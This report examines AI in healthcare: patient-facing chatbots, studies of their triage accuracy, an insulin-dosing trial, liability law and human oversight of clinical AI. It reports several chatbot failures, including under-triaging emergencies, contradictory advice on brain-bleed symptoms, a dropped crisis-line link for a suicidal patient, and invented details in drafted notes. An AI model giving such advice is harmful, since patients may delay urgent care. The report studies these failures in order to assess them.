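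Users can link ChatGPT to their records from some US hospital systems and to sleep and exercise data from a phone. It can then compare a new blood test with earlier ones or summarize what has changed since the last appointment. Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora analiza la actividad física y salud en Android* (2026) reports that ChatGPT cannot change a hospital's records. A patient who finds a false diagnosis can remove it from their ChatGPT profile, but their doctors will still see it.

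### The case for building for patients

In *Why the future of AI in medicine is patient-facing*, Son (2025) argues that developers are building for the wrong users. Son, a neurosurgeon, uses OpenEvidence and other clinical AI tools every week. He writes that with these tools, the doctor asks the AI and then translates its advice for the patient, who still depends on the doctor. He would give patients an AI that knows their history and helps them decide when they need a clinician and what to ask.

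AI that patients use directly could help people who struggle to get care. In KFF's March poll, one in five people who used AI for health said cost or access was a major reason. According to Texas 2036's *AI is reshaping how some Americans get health information*, 40% of uninsured adults used AI for health, compared with 31% of insured adults.

Campos, a patient advocate, describes using several chatbots when his elderly father developed a severe itchy rash and the first available dermatology appointment was months away. He gave them his father's notes, blood tests and photographs of the rash, and they suggested a link with his father's chronic kidney disease. Campos drew up a plan that included diet changes, moisturizer and steroid cream. He checked it by searching online and emailing medical professionals, then used the chatbots to translate it into Portuguese for his father. The rash improved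 significantly within ten days. It might have cleared up anyway, and few patients have a relative with so much practice with LLMs.

Patients can also use AI for purposes that a hospital did not buy its software to serve. Campos, who has a genetic heart condition, uses it to compare treatments and prepare for appointments. He and his co-authors worry that insurers or health systems will train LLMs and require clinicians to follow them against their own judgement. A patient's own chatbot has no target for the length of a rehabilitation stay, unlike the naviHealth staff who used nH Predict.

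In *AI replacing doctors is not the point of AI in medicine*, Turken (2026), an internist, goes further and proposes "patient-operated health care". He argues that doctors' legal authority dates from a time when medical knowledge was scarce, and that someone without medical training can now do very well on specialists' open-book exams with ChatGPT. He wants to find the parts of care that no longer need a doctor. For example, a US Food and Drug Administration rule lets companies sell some medicines without a prescription if buyers first complete a safeguard such as a digital questionnaire. Turken still expects clinicians to perform high-stakes procedures and make difficult judgements. He founded a company that makes a health agent for patients with complex conditions, so he has a commercial interest in patient-operated care.

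### Objections

A chatbot cannot examine anyone. AI Consult prompted Njeri to check the feverish baby's heart, but she had to listen to his chest to find the problem. A parent describing the same baby to a chatbot might not have known that his heart was beating fast. Connected records provide some of the missing context, but they don't include symptoms that nobody has noticed.

Patients may also be falsely reassured by a chatbot and stay at home. About 42% of people who used AI for advice on physical health did not follow up with a professional, according to KFF figures in Fierce Healthcare's *3 in 10 adults turn to AI or social media for health*. Many of them probably did not need to, and avoiding unnecessary visits is one of the technology's benefits. The survey cannot show how many needed care and missed it.

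The access argument is weaker if the people with the least access to care are also the least able to use the tools. Campos notes that using even a free chatbot well requires English, numeracy, medical literacy and critical thinking, and that paid versions can process more of a patient's history at once. People interviewed in Britain for *Cautious optimism* worried that disability, language or money would exclude some patients.

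Patients who use their own chatbot are subject to its owner's incentives instead of the hospital's. Goldman (2026), in *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Health in a push to become a hub*, describes OpenAI's aim of making ChatGPT a center for personal health data. With that aim, OpenAI has a reason to keep users coming back, even when a clinic would serve them better.

OpenAI says it does not use synced health data to target advertising or train its foundation models. But it may use conversations that mention the data to improve its models unless the user turns off a setting, Infobae reports. The health feature lacks the contract that hospitals and insurers need under HIPAA, the US medical privacy law, and OpenAI says the feature is not suitable for clinical use. About three-quarters of US adults are concerned about the privacy of health information that people give to AI tools, according to PBS.

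### What happened when people asked chatbots for help

Turken's point about exams assumes that patients can get a chatbot to apply its knowledge to their own case. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, tested this at Oxford with 1,298 adults in the UK. Each participant read one or two of ten medical scenarios and imagined being the patient at home. They named the conditions they thought relevant and chose what to do, on a five-point scale from self-care to calling an ambulance. The researchers randomly assigned them to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or whatever they would normally use, which was mostly internet search or their own knowledge.

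| How often a relevant condition came up | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the model's answer, given the full scenario | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| In the model's conversation with a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| In the participant's final answer | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |

The first drop occurred partly because participants left out information. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations closely, and in 16 of them the opening message gave only part of the necessary information. Some people asked narrow questions, such as whether the problem could be related to stress. The models also made mistakes. Two participants described the symptoms of a brain hemorrhage in very similar words, and the chatbot told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

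The second drop came after a chatbot had mentioned a relevant condition. The chatbots suggested an average of 2.2 conditions per conversation, and 34% of these suggestions were correct. Of the conditions participants listed in their final answers, 39% were correct, so participants were only slightly better than the chatbots at separating good suggestions from bad ones.

People without an assigned chatbot had 1.76 times the odds of identifying a relevant condition compared with people who were assigned one. The groups did not differ clearly in choosing what to do, and overall only 43% of the choices were right. Even with the full scenario, the models chose correctly 56% of the time on average, so better communication alone would not have solved that problem.

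All three models are now old, and newer ones may be better at asking for missing details. Participants also imagined an illness from a written description, whereas a sick person can answer a follow-up question about how the pain feels. But the study still gives a good reason to test new chatbots with people, because when Bean and colleagues replaced the participants with LLMs playing patients, the results were better and only weakly related to real people's results.

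### Tests of chatbots' advice on urgency

In *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) reported that OpenAI's health tool under-triaged 52% of emergencies, meaning that it recommended less urgent care than the patient needed. They wrote 60 case descriptions and tested the tool on 16 variations of each, changing details such as the patient's race or whether a relative had played down the symptoms.

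The 52% comes from only two medical situations, an asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis. The researchers described each with and without test results, and the variations on these descriptions produced 64 emergency responses. ChatGPT Health under-triaged the patient in 33 of them, including 28 for asthma. In one asthma case, its response identified a rising carbon dioxide level as an early sign that the patient was not breathing well enough, but did not send the patient to the emergency department. In a separate test of stroke, anaphylaxis, meningitis and a torn aorta, none of its 128 responses under-triaged the patient.

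The prompts told the AI to choose one of four letters and not to ask questions, which is not how patients use a chatbot. Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, gave the same emergencies to six other models in different formats:

| Message and form of answer | Under-triaged |
|---|---|
| Original prompt, answered with a letter | 17% |
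| Message in a patient's style, answered in ordinary text | 50% |
| Message in a patient's style, answered with a letter | 21% |

Free text produced the highest rate, although a more natural conversation might have been expected to help. In all of those cases, the model had recommended same-day care. The scale had no option between "within 24 to 48 hours" and "emergency department now", so the graders scored same-day care as the less urgent of the two. Many free-text answers also told patients to seek more urgent care depending on something they should check or report, which a test of a single reply cannot follow up.

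The evidence therefore does not show that chatbots miss half of all emergencies. But same-day care may be too slow for someone struggling to breathe, and Fraile Navarro and colleagues did not test ChatGPT Health itself.

Ramaswamy and colleagues found another failure that the answer format is also unlikely to explain. When a patient said he had thought about taking a lot of pills, ChatGPT Health showed a link to a crisis line in all 16 responses. When the same message included normal blood test results, which do not make a suicidal patient safer, it showed the link in none, although both versions used the same format.

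Newer chatbots differ considerably in how often they under-triage, or recommend less urgent care than a patient needs. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* compared three chatbots on questions about breathing problems. Among 50 high-risk responses from each, ChatGPT-5.5 under-triaged in 8%, Gemini 3.5 Flash in 16% and Grok 4.1 in 22%. Patients choosing a chatbot are unlikely to know these figures.

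### Why the insulin assistant worked

The insulin trial that Emanuel and his co-authors cite had better results with much simpler software. In *Use of Voice-Based Conversational Artificial Intelligence for Basal Insulin Prescription Management*, Nayak, Vakili and colleagues (2023) studied 32 adults with type 2 diabetes for eight weeks. Half received a smart speaker that adjusted their once-daily insulin, and clinicians adjusted the others' doses as usual.

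Before the software gave any advice, the patient's clinician chose a starting dose, a target range for blood sugar and the rules for changing the dose. Each day, the patient told a smart speaker their latest readings and how much insulin they had taken. The software applied the rules and announced the next dose. The conversation took about two minutes, and clinicians could see the data as it came in.

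| | Smart speaker | Usual care |
|---|---|---|
| Median time to the right dose | 15 days | More than 56 days |
| Dose adjustments per patient | 7.3 | 1.6 |
| Patients whose blood sugar came under control | 81% | 25% |
| Insulin taken as prescribed | 83% | 50% |

The software worked largely because it could change the dose often. Patients in both groups saw a diabetes clinician an average of 1.3 times during the trial, so those in usual care had few chances to have their dose adjusted. The usual-care patients also had a smart speaker that reminded them to record their readings, so reminders alone do not explain the difference.

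The task also suited automation. The software had one decision to make, and each new reading showed whether the last dose had been too high or too low. It reduced the dose after each of the 11 mild episodes of low blood sugar in the group using it, and neither group had a severe episode. By contrast, a chatbot asked about a headache has to identify which facts matter, and may never get feedback on whether its advice was right.

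The trial is weaker evidence for autonomous AI than Emanuel and his co-authors suggest. Nayak and colleagues write that they did not design the technology to decide doses independently. In effect, a human was on the loop, and clinicians changed the rules or the dose for four of the 16 patients. The trial was also small, and the researchers who ran it had built the software. They screened 330 people to enroll 32, and excluded people who could not use the technology at home.

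Nayak still sees such tools as a way to widen access. "People simply don't have that much access to care," he told Stanford Medicine (2024). A larger trial of 368 adults supports the idea for another structured task. *Effectiveness of Artificial Intelligence Systems in Healthcare* reports that 31.7% of people with prediabetes met their goals for weight, activity or blood sugar with an AI coach, compared with 31.9% with a human coach.

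Measured feedback does not always make an AI tool more effective. *Clinical Effectiveness, Safety, and Implementation of Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Insulin Management Systems* describes an AI tool for type 1 diabetes that adapted its advice to each patient but controlled blood sugar no better than an ordinary dose calculator. Patients accepted 79% of the AI's mealtime doses, compared with 94% of the calculator's. Like clinicians, patients sometimes override AI advice, and the trial could not show whether these patients were right to do so.

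### When a patient's AI disagrees with the clinician

Many patients do not tell their doctors when they have consulted AI. In a survey by Zocdoc, an appointment-booking company, 23% of patients said they had hidden it, and another 24% said they would, most often to avoid feeling judged. Among clinicians, 83% said they had corrected AI errors, and 63% said this lengthened appointments, according to Particle.news' *One-Third of U.S. Adults Now Use AI Chatbots for Health*. A company survey is weak evidence of how many patients hide their AI use, but embarrassment would help explain why so few physicians in the AMA's survey said most of their patients disclosed it.

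Bobby Mukkamala, the AMA's president, told PBS he loves it when patients arrive with "more evolved questions" after using AI. He calls the technology "an assistant but not an expert". That is fair for a chatbot that has not examined the patient, but it does not settle who is right in a particular disagreement.

Suppose the patient with the disputed thyroid nodule had uploaded the written ultrasound report to a chatbot, which advised a biopsy. The endocrinologist has seen the images and felt the patient's neck, and may have good reason to disagree. But the chatbot's advice might also reflect a family history of thyroid cancer that the endocrinologist missed. Checking what the patient asked and which records the chatbot had would show whether the disagreement is about the facts or about what to do. This would take a few minutes of the appointment, but a patient who leaves unconvinced may ask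 the chatbot again.

### Alerts that arrive before care

A smartwatch or heart monitor can warn a patient within minutes, but the patient may wait weeks for an appointment. Price and Von Raesfeld (2026), in *Real-World Data Needs Real-World Doctors*, call the result "early awareness without early care". The patient watches for symptoms, searches for explanations and worries, with no clinician available to say whether the warning matters.

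Price and Von Raesfeld want patients and clinicians to help decide which alerts to send, what threshold should trigger them, and how quickly someone should respond. They recommend paying both groups for this work and giving them votes on the design. Their editorial does not test whether this would improve care.

A clinic could instead hold back an alert until someone was free to discuss it. This would spare some patients needless worry, but it would also withhold information about their own bodies, and some could have used the time to find care elsewhere. A clinic could send urgent alerts immediately, with instructions on where to go, and let patients choose in advance whether to receive less urgent ones before a clinician has reviewed them.

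### Patients' say over their clinicians' AI

Patients also have an interest in the AI that clinicians use on them. Campos cites a survey from before LLMs were widespread in which six in ten people said they would be uncomfortable if their provider relied on AI. He also describes a patient who had exchanged friendly messages about refills and appointments with "Jennifer" at her clinic, and who learned that Jennifer was a chatbot when she arrived and asked to say hello.

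Some states require that patients be told when AI is used in their care. Since January 2025, California has required clinics and hospitals to label AI-generated messages about a patient's clinical information and explain how to reach a person. The law exempts messages that a licensed clinician has read and reviewed. This exemption depends heavily on the quality of the review, which was poor in Biro's simulation. Texas requires clinicians who use AI for diagnosis to tell their patients.

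Telling patients about AI is easier than letting them refuse it. A doctor can switch off an ambient scribe for one visit and type the note. A hospital would find it harder to exclude one patient from a sepsis score that runs on every chart, and the patient would lose a possible warning. In breast screening, a woman who declined AI might need a second radiologist to read her mammogram. A hospital could reasonably let patients refuse AI where it has a safe alternative, and otherwise explain the consequences.

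Other patients may want AI that their clinician would rather not use. The clinician may have good reason to refuse if the tool is unreliable. Patients who have access to their records can consult an AI themselves, but they usually still need a clinician to order a scan or a biopsy. A clinician who refuses to run the tool can still read the result the patient brings and explain why it does or does not change the plan.

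## Who is responsible for errors and what the law requires of oversight

When AI advice contributes to an injury, the patient may have a claim against the clinician who used the advice, the hospital that installed the tool or the company that made it. Courts have decided few such cases, so all three have to guess how a judge or jury would divide the blame, and their guesses influence care before anyone sues.

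### Following wrong advice and rejecting right advice

Malpractice law in the United States and Britain rests mainly on negligence. An injured patient must show that the clinician fell below the standard of care, roughly what a competent colleague in the same field would have done, and that this caused the injury. An AI error does not by itself make the clinician negligent, but having followed the AI's advice is not a sufficient defense.

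Price, Gerke and Cohen worked through the combinations in a 2019 *JAMA* article, *Potential Liability for Physicians Using Artificial Intelligence*. In simplified form, this is the clinician's position when the decision turns out badly for the patient:

| | Clinician follows the advice | Clinician rejects the advice |
|---|---|---|
| AI recommends usual care | Fairly safe, because a competent colleague would have done the same | Exposed, because the clinician departed from usual care |
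| AI recommends unusual care | Exposed, because the clinician departed from usual care | Fairly safe, even if the AI was right |

The rule gives clinicians a reason to use AI mainly to confirm what they would have done anyway. If a tool correctly recommends an unusual dose for an unusual patient, a doctor who prescribes the standard dose instead has a good legal defence, even though the patient does worse.

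Legal risk instead favors following advice to do an extra test, as with the disputed thyroid nodule. A needless biopsy probably gives the patient no grounds for a lawsuit, but an endocrinologist who wrongly declines one has to explain why nobody acted on a cancer warning in the chart.

*Doctors, Bots And The Buck* (Phillips, 2026) reports that Medical Protection, a British organisation that defends doctors against claims, describes the same dilemma. A doctor who rejects sound AI advice may be accused of negligence, and one who follows unsound advice may become the "liability sink", the easiest person to sue.

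The standard of care can also change. Tambone, Campanozzi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Automation*, use the term "professional exigibility" for the point at which a validated AI tool is so established, accessible and integrated into practice that patients can reasonably expect a clinician to consider it. A doctor who ignored the tool after that point could be negligent. The threshold would vary between countries, and perhaps between hospitals, since a rural clinic cannot consult software it does not have.

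Fear of liability can change decisions even without a lawsuit. *Liability and Standard of Care in AI-Driven Psychiatric Practice* (Madeira, Águas and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey of 254 Italian psychiatrists, most of whom reported practising defensively under legal pressure. The survey was not about AI, but a suicide-risk score would give psychiatrists another reason to practise defensively. A psychiatrist who discharged a patient despite a high score would have to justify the decision if the patient later died, but would be less likely to face questions for detaining the patient unnecessarily.

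Madeira and colleagues want courts and professional bodies to judge clinicians by their reasoning. Under their standard of "justified integration", a psychiatrist should know what the tool is for and where it fails, check its output against the patient's case, and record the reasons for following or rejecting it in high-stakes decisions. Requiring reasons for either choice would remove some of the pressure to accept the output, but it would also add paperwork. *Artificial Intelligence in Gynecology and Obstetrics* suggests a narrower rule, that clinicians record their interpretation when the AI's output materially affects care, so that someone could later reconstruct what happened.

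### How jurors and the public assign blame

Experiments with mock jurors give some idea of how ordinary people would apply these rules. In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (2021), Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer gave 2,000 US adults one of four scenarios in which an AI recommended standard or nonstandard care, the physician accepted or rejected the advice, and the patient was harmed. When the AI recommended standard care, participants judged a physician who accepted the advice less harshly than one who rejected it. When it recommended nonstandard care, they did not judge a physician who rejected the advice and gave standard care less harshly than one who accepted it.

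The second result differs from the legal analysis in the table, under which standard care is a good defence whatever the AI recommended. Jurors may therefore be more willing than lawyers assume to accept a doctor's reliance on unusual AI advice.

In a 2025 experiment published in *NEJM AI*, Bernstein and colleagues asked participants to judge a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed or a lung cancer. Participants were more likely to hold the radiologist liable if an AI tool had flagged the abnormality than if the AI had missed it too. They judged the radiologist less harshly when told how often the AI made mistakes. A radiologist who overrides a tool that is usually wrong therefore has a better defence if the hospital can produce figures for the tool's false-alarm rate.

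In 2026 studies of public blame, people blamed the hospital less when a physician was involved, but only if the involvement was substantive. If courts took a similar view, a hospital could not protect itself by having a doctor sign whatever the software produced.

These experiments do not predict verdicts precisely, because participants usually read a short description alone, while real jurors hear expert witnesses and argue with one another. Many malpractice claims also never reach a jury.

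### Does "clinician in the loop" shift responsibility to doctors?

In their May 2026 article in *The BMJ*, Toro-Tobon and colleagues call the clinician in the loop "a flawed solution for AI oversight". They point out that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the European Union and the World Health Organization all recommend that clinicians review and approve AI outputs. The idea comes from engineering, and it is attractive because hospitals can adopt new systems quickly while relying on a person to catch errors.

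Toro-Tobon and colleagues object that this assumes clinicians can reliably correct complex software while looking after patients. Clinicians already work at the limits of their time and attention, and they often cannot see how the software reached its answer. If they miss an error, they are held responsible for a product they did not design. The developer also has less reason to fix errors that clinicians are supposed to catch.

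The evidence supports the BMJ argument's premise that clinicians can't be relied on to catch AI errors. In Biro's simulation, most physicians missed each error planted in the drafted messages. But clinician review can still catch some errors, and the physicians who edited g-AMIE's notes corrected details that the AI had invented. The BMJ argument is strongest against developers and regulators who treat clinician review as a reason to require less testing.

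A 2025 brief in *JAMA Health Forum* makes a related point about doctors' welfare. It describes a "no-win" position in which physicians must rely on opaque tools and bear full accountability for the results, and warns that the strain could itself lead to burnout and mistakes, according to Medical Economics' *Are physicians at fault for AI errors?*

### The American Medical Association's division of duties

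The AMA addressed this question three times in the autumn of 2026. On October 13 it released a nonbinding framework for AI that performs clinical functions. Under the framework, how far a physician, hospital or developer must answer for harm depends on how much power and control they had over the tool, what they knew about its risks, and whether they could have averted or limited the damage, as Kallur explains in *American Medical Association Releases AI Governance Framework*.

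*AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI* (Vaidya, 2026) describes an American Medical Association issue brief that sets out separate responsibilities for physicians, developers and healthcare organizations. The association argues that physicians should not have to prevent an AI tool from harming patients when they don't control much of its development and deployment.

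Applied to a missed case of sepsis, the principle of control would divide responsibility roughly like this:

| Why the patient went untreated | Who could best have prevented it |
|---|---|
| The developer trained the model to recognize cases that clinicians had already spotted | The developer |
| The hospital set the alert threshold too high, or muted repeat alerts for too long | The hospital |
| The alert appeared, and the doctor dismissed it without looking at the patient | The doctor |
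| The alert appeared after 30 false ones in the same shift, and the doctor dismissed it | The hospital and the doctor, and perhaps the developer |

The last row probably describes the most common kind of case. Madeira and colleagues also expect mixed fault to be common. They would make developers responsible for design and validation, hospitals for local testing, training and monitoring, and clinicians for judgement about the individual patient.

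On November 9, the AMA's House of Delegates resolved to lobby for legal protection for physicians who reject an AI tool's advice or don't use the tool. It also wants the vendor, manufacturer or distributor to be liable when a defective product harms a patient, according to NewsBreak's *AMA Seeks Legal Protection for Doctors Who Reject AI Advice*.

### The case for holding clinicians to account

A clinician who has the power to override must answer for using it. Otherwise a doctor could dismiss a correct warning out of haste or habit and face no consequences. The AMA's November policy is open to this objection. Suppose a sound tool correctly flags sepsis, the doctor carelessly ignores the warning and the patient dies. The vendor would not be liable, because the product worked. If the law also protected the doctor for declining the advice, the family might have nobody to sue. Legislators could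 avoid this by protecting only reasonable refusals, but a doctor who refuses reasonably should already have a defence to a negligence claim.

State regulators have traditionally placed most of the responsibility on physicians. The Federation of State Medical Boards, whose members license and discipline US doctors, issued principles that Jesse Ehrenfeld, a former president of the American Medical Association (AMA), read as making physicians solely liable for harm from AI tools. He told Law360 that the AMA favors shared liability, assigned to whoever is best placed to reduce the harm. Glenn Cohen, a Harvard law professor, was surprised by the emphasis on physicians and suggested that hospitals should bear some liability if they buy or introduce AI badly. Australian government guidance also keeps clinicians responsible for checking the records and results they act on, according to Mondaq's *Artificial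 Intelligence In Healthcare*.

The two sides disagree mainly about cases in which a careful clinician with more time might have caught the AI's mistake. Few people think a doctor should be held responsible for a hidden software fault, or should be free to ignore a patient's symptoms because the AI did. Holding the clinician responsible for the disputed cases encourages checking, but the hospital can still set a pace too fast for anyone to check the AI's output. Holding the hospital responsible gives it a reason to schedule time for review.

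Most countries have no specific rules on who is liable for errors involving medical AI. In a World Health Organization survey of Europe released in November 2025, only four countries reported liability standards for AI errors, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *AI liability*.

### The European Union

The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, divides duties between the provider of an AI system, usually its developer, and the deployer, which in healthcare is usually a hospital or clinic. Most clinical decision support counts as high-risk.

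Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, stay alert to automation bias, disregard or reverse an output, and stop the system. Article 26 requires the hospital to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The hospital must also follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system and keep its logs. Dennstädt, Hastings and colleagues (2026), in *The EU AI Act*, write that breaches of the high-risk rules can bring fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover.

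Article 26 partly addresses the BMJ complaint, because the hospital must do more than name a doctor as overseer. But the article sets no limit on how many outputs one person may oversee. A trained radiologist with full authority and ten seconds per scan might satisfy the wording but catch few errors.

The Act's high-risk duties apply later to medical devices than to other high-risk systems. Dennstädt and colleagues say the duties become enforceable in August 2026, but Madeira and colleagues note longer transitions for some AI in regulated products. For AI that is high-risk because it is a medical device, the original date was August 2027, and in November 2025 the European Commission proposed extending this to August 2028. On either date, the duties do not yet apply to those devices in December 2026. Hospitals could use the time to prepare, since only 26% of the hospital representatives in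 an EU study that Dennstädt and colleagues cite felt ready.

Liability rules separate from these duties determine who compensates an injured patient. The revised Product Liability Directive, which member states must apply from December 9, 2026, covers software. A patient can claim for a defective product without proving that the developer was careless, and a court can presume a defect if the company withholds relevant evidence or if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. The directive does not cover a hospital's misuse of a sound tool, so those claims depend on each country's negligence law. A proposed AI Liability Directive would have made fault-based claims easier, but the Commission listed it for withdrawal because it saw no prospect of agreement.

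In England and Wales, courts have held that software on its own is not a "product" under the 1987 law on defective goods. Phillips notes that the law would cover a fridge containing AI but generally not a standalone diagnostic tool. Patients have to rely on negligence claims instead, and they may bring these against the doctor first because the doctor's part is the easiest to identify. The Law Commission plans to review the law.

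### US federal rules

The main federal rule on clinical decision support turns on whether a clinician can check the software's reasoning. Under the 21st Century Cures Act, software escapes regulation as a medical device if it meets all of these conditions:

- It does not analyze a medical image or a signal from a diagnostic device.
- It displays or analyzes medical information about a patient, or general medical information such as guidelines.
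- It supports or gives recommendations to a health professional about a patient's care.
- The professional can independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that they do not have to rely primarily on the software.

Software that reads medical images fails the first condition. A patient chatbot fails the third because it advises patients rather than professionals, although the FDA may still choose not to regulate it or may treat it as general wellness software. The last condition is the hardest to apply. A doctor can check an antibiotic recommendation that links to the guideline and the patient's kidney results, but has much less to check when a tool calculates a risk score from dozens of inputs without explaining how they produced the number.

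The condition concerns what the product makes possible, not whether the clinician has time to open the guideline or has opened it. Explanations can also make advice look checkable without helping anyone catch its errors, as Spitzer and colleagues found with radiologists.

In its 2022 guidance on these conditions, the FDA took a strict view of urgent decisions, because a clinician in a hurry may not have time to review the basis for a recommendation, and it treated software that warns of sepsis as a device. But Cognizant's *Who is accountable when clinical AI gets it wrong?* (2026) notes that hospitals had already adopted Epic's sepsis model as decision support without FDA clearance, which left oversight to each hospital. In January 2026 the agency revised the guidance and relaxed its approach to software that gives a single recommendation when only one option is clinically appropriate. Sivaraman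 and colleagues' experiment provides some support for that change, since a single recommendation worked at least as well as a list.

Since January 2025, a separate federal rule has required certified EHRs to let users see details of the predictive tools the vendor supplies, including the intended use, the inputs, the training data, and the results of accuracy and fairness tests. This information is more useful to the committee choosing a tool than to a nurse answering an alert. In December 2025, the Department of Health and Human Services proposed removing these requirements as part of a wider cut to its EHR rules. Without them, a hospital would need to secure the same information in its contract, and a small hospital has little bargaining power with Epic.

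### State laws on judgement and the right to override

California has gone furthest in writing clinicians' judgement into law with AB 1979, which the California Nurses Association sponsored. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the bill on September 30, 2026, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027.

The duty weakened as the bill moved through the legislature. The April draft would have required hospitals and clinics to ensure that no clinical decision rested solely on AI output, and that a licensed professional exercised independent judgement when approving one, according to the Medical Board of California's *Legislative Analysis* (2026). By July, the bill would require them only to take "reasonable steps" to ensure that the professional "retains the ability" to exercise such judgement, according to the board's analysis of the amended bill.

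The California Hospital Association had objected to the stricter wording. It argued that the duty would make a hospital responsible for a clinician's thinking, which it called an "accountability mismatch". It also argued that the definitions would cover almost any workflow involving AI, even a discharge summary from an AI scribe. The first objection has some force, because a hospital cannot see whether a doctor who clicked "approve" had thought about the patient. But it can control how many approvals it expects in an hour. The final law leaves open whether an impossible workload deprives a clinician of the ability to judge.

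AB 1979 also forbids hospitals, clinics and medical practices from using AI to independently perform clinical functions that require a license, so a California clinic apparently could not copy Utah's acne pilot. The law exempts tasks such as booking appointments and processing payments. State licensing boards will enforce it and can seek a court order against unlicensed practice, according to Sheppard's *California Enacts New Safeguards For Clinical AI And Health Care Chatbot Privacy* (2026).

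California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed *CA AB2575*, the bill that would have done most to protect clinicians' ability to override AI tools. It would have required hospitals to tell staff in writing that they could override a tool when the standard of care called for it, and banned retaliation against workers for following or rejecting its output. If a clinician followed wrong advice from an AI tool, developers and hospitals could not have argued that the clinician's failure to override it was a "superseding cause", a later event that relieves them of responsibility. The clinician could still have been liable under the bill.

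A committee of the California Board of Behavioral Sciences (2026), which licenses therapists and social workers, worried that an early version of the bill might shield employees from professional accountability altogether. A later version banned only retaliation based *solely* on an override, and confirmed that workers still had to meet the standard of care. Newsom then called the "solely based on" test impractical, according to Holland & Knight's *Keeping Humans In The Loop* (2026). He added that the labor commissioner, who would have handled complaints, lacked the expertise to judge clinical care. The test would also have been hard for workers to meet, because an employer can nearly always find a second reason to discipline someone.

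Two other California laws fill part of the gap. From July 2027, SB 947 will stop employers from disciplining or dismissing workers on the basis of software output alone. If a hospital's software ranked nurses by how often they overrode alerts, a manager would need other evidence before disciplining a nurse for a low ranking. From January 2027, SB 503 will require developers to document a tool's training data, performance and foreseeable risks of bias for hospitals, which must then monitor the tool's effects. In California, SB 503 would preserve some of the information that the federal proposal would remove.

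Other states have narrower rules. Texas requires clinicians who use AI for diagnosis to review the records the AI creates. Illinois, Maine, Rhode Island and Vermont require a qualified professional to provide psychotherapy, while Utah allows mental health chatbots that disclose they are AI, according to National Law Review's *AI in Psychotherapy*. Several states also restrict insurers' use of AI in coverage denials.

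### Four loops around one sepsis alert

Most of these laws focus on the moment when a clinician reads the AI's output. The American Medical Informatics Association (AMIA) argues that oversight at that point comes too late to be the only safeguard. AMIA's *Proposed Policy Positions* of 2026 divide human-in-the-loop oversight into four loops. In the design loop, clinicians and patients help build and refine the tool. The governance loop covers who approves it, on what evidence and for which uses. In the clinical loop, someone accepts, changes or overrides the output at the point of care. In the learning loop, people monitor the tool after launch and manage its updates.

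AMIA describes the loops in general terms. For a sepsis alert in a hospital's EHR, they might work like this:

| Loop | Who acts | What they need to know | What they can stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design | The vendor, with nurses, doctors and patients | How the model defines sepsis, and whether staff could act on a warning in time | The vendor can withdraw or redesign the model |
| Governance | A hospital committee | Results on the hospital's own patients, and how many false alarms each ward can handle | The committee can refuse the tool, change its threshold or switch it off |
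| Clinical | The nurse and doctor | The score, the data behind it and the patient's condition | They can reject one alert |
| Learning | A monitoring team | Alerts, responses, updates and missed cases across the hospital | The team can suspend the alert or restore an earlier version, if the hospital lets it |

The nurse, who has the best information about the patient, has the least power over the tool. Suppose an update on a Friday evening doubles the number of false alarms. By midnight, a nurse may suspect that something is wrong, but can only keep rejecting alerts one at a time. The monitoring team could confirm the fault from the logs, but may not look at them until Monday. To stop the false alarms sooner, the hospital would need a number for the nurse to call and someone on duty with permission to switch the alert off.

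*Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) uses radiology as an example and proposes giving senior radiologists and safety staff the authority to suspend the AI, limit its use or require retraining. They would work from logs of the AI's outputs and the clinicians' responses. The review of obstetric AI adds that a hospital should plan how to withdraw a high-risk tool before introducing it.

AMIA also lists minimum conditions for oversight, including openness about training data, clear statements of a tool's limits, and explanations that people review even if a second AI also does. It wants federal law to set these conditions, because differing state rules could lead to different decisions in similar cases and subject companies to conflicting requirements. A single national standard would be simpler for hospital groups that operate in several states, but it would also replace California's protections with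 whatever rules Congress passed.

AMIA proposes reserving the strictest regulation for autonomous systems and describes tools that work through a clinician as "generally seen as lower risk". But elsewhere it insists that having a clinician check the output is not an adequate safeguard. If that is right, regulators should not assume that a tool is low-risk because a clinician checks its output. They would need to know how often the clinician catches its errors.

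### Oversight after launch

Hospitals seem to put much more effort into involving clinicians in development and testing than into keeping their oversight after launch. *AI Deployment Ends Clinician Safety Oversight* (Yesil, 2026), a review of clinical AI deployments in 12 studies, found that nearly all the projects had involved doctors in development and testing, but none reported a formal way for clinicians to keep overseeing the tool after launch. The review proposed a six-point checklist that runs from design to maintenance.

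The review cannot establish Yesil's conclusion that oversight ends when the software goes live, because a research team may leave routine monitoring out of its paper and 12 studies are a small sample. Some organizations do monitor their tools. Mayo Clinic searched its logs for malfunctioning alerts, and Penda tracked how often its clinical officers left red alerts unresolved. Still, if formal oversight were routine, at least one of the 12 studies would probably have mentioned it.

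*End-to-End Evaluation and Governance of an EHR-Embedded AI Agent for Clinicians* (2026) cites a review of 35 governance frameworks and similarly notes that real examples of governance in practice remain rare. Its system combines controlled experiments, clinician feedback, technical monitoring and cost tracking for one AI agent. This shows that continuous oversight is feasible, at least for a team that designed its tool to be monitored. A hospital that buys a finished product may not be able to collect the same data.

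Part of the difficulty is technical. *Monitoring AI Systems In Production* (Gauci, 2026) reports that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology found no validated methods or agreed measures for monitoring AI in everyday use. Reliable correct answers to compare with the AI's output are often unavailable at scale. For example, the measured accuracy of Epic's updated sepsis model depends on how sepsis is defined, so two hospitals could monitor it conscientiously and still disagree about whether it was safe.

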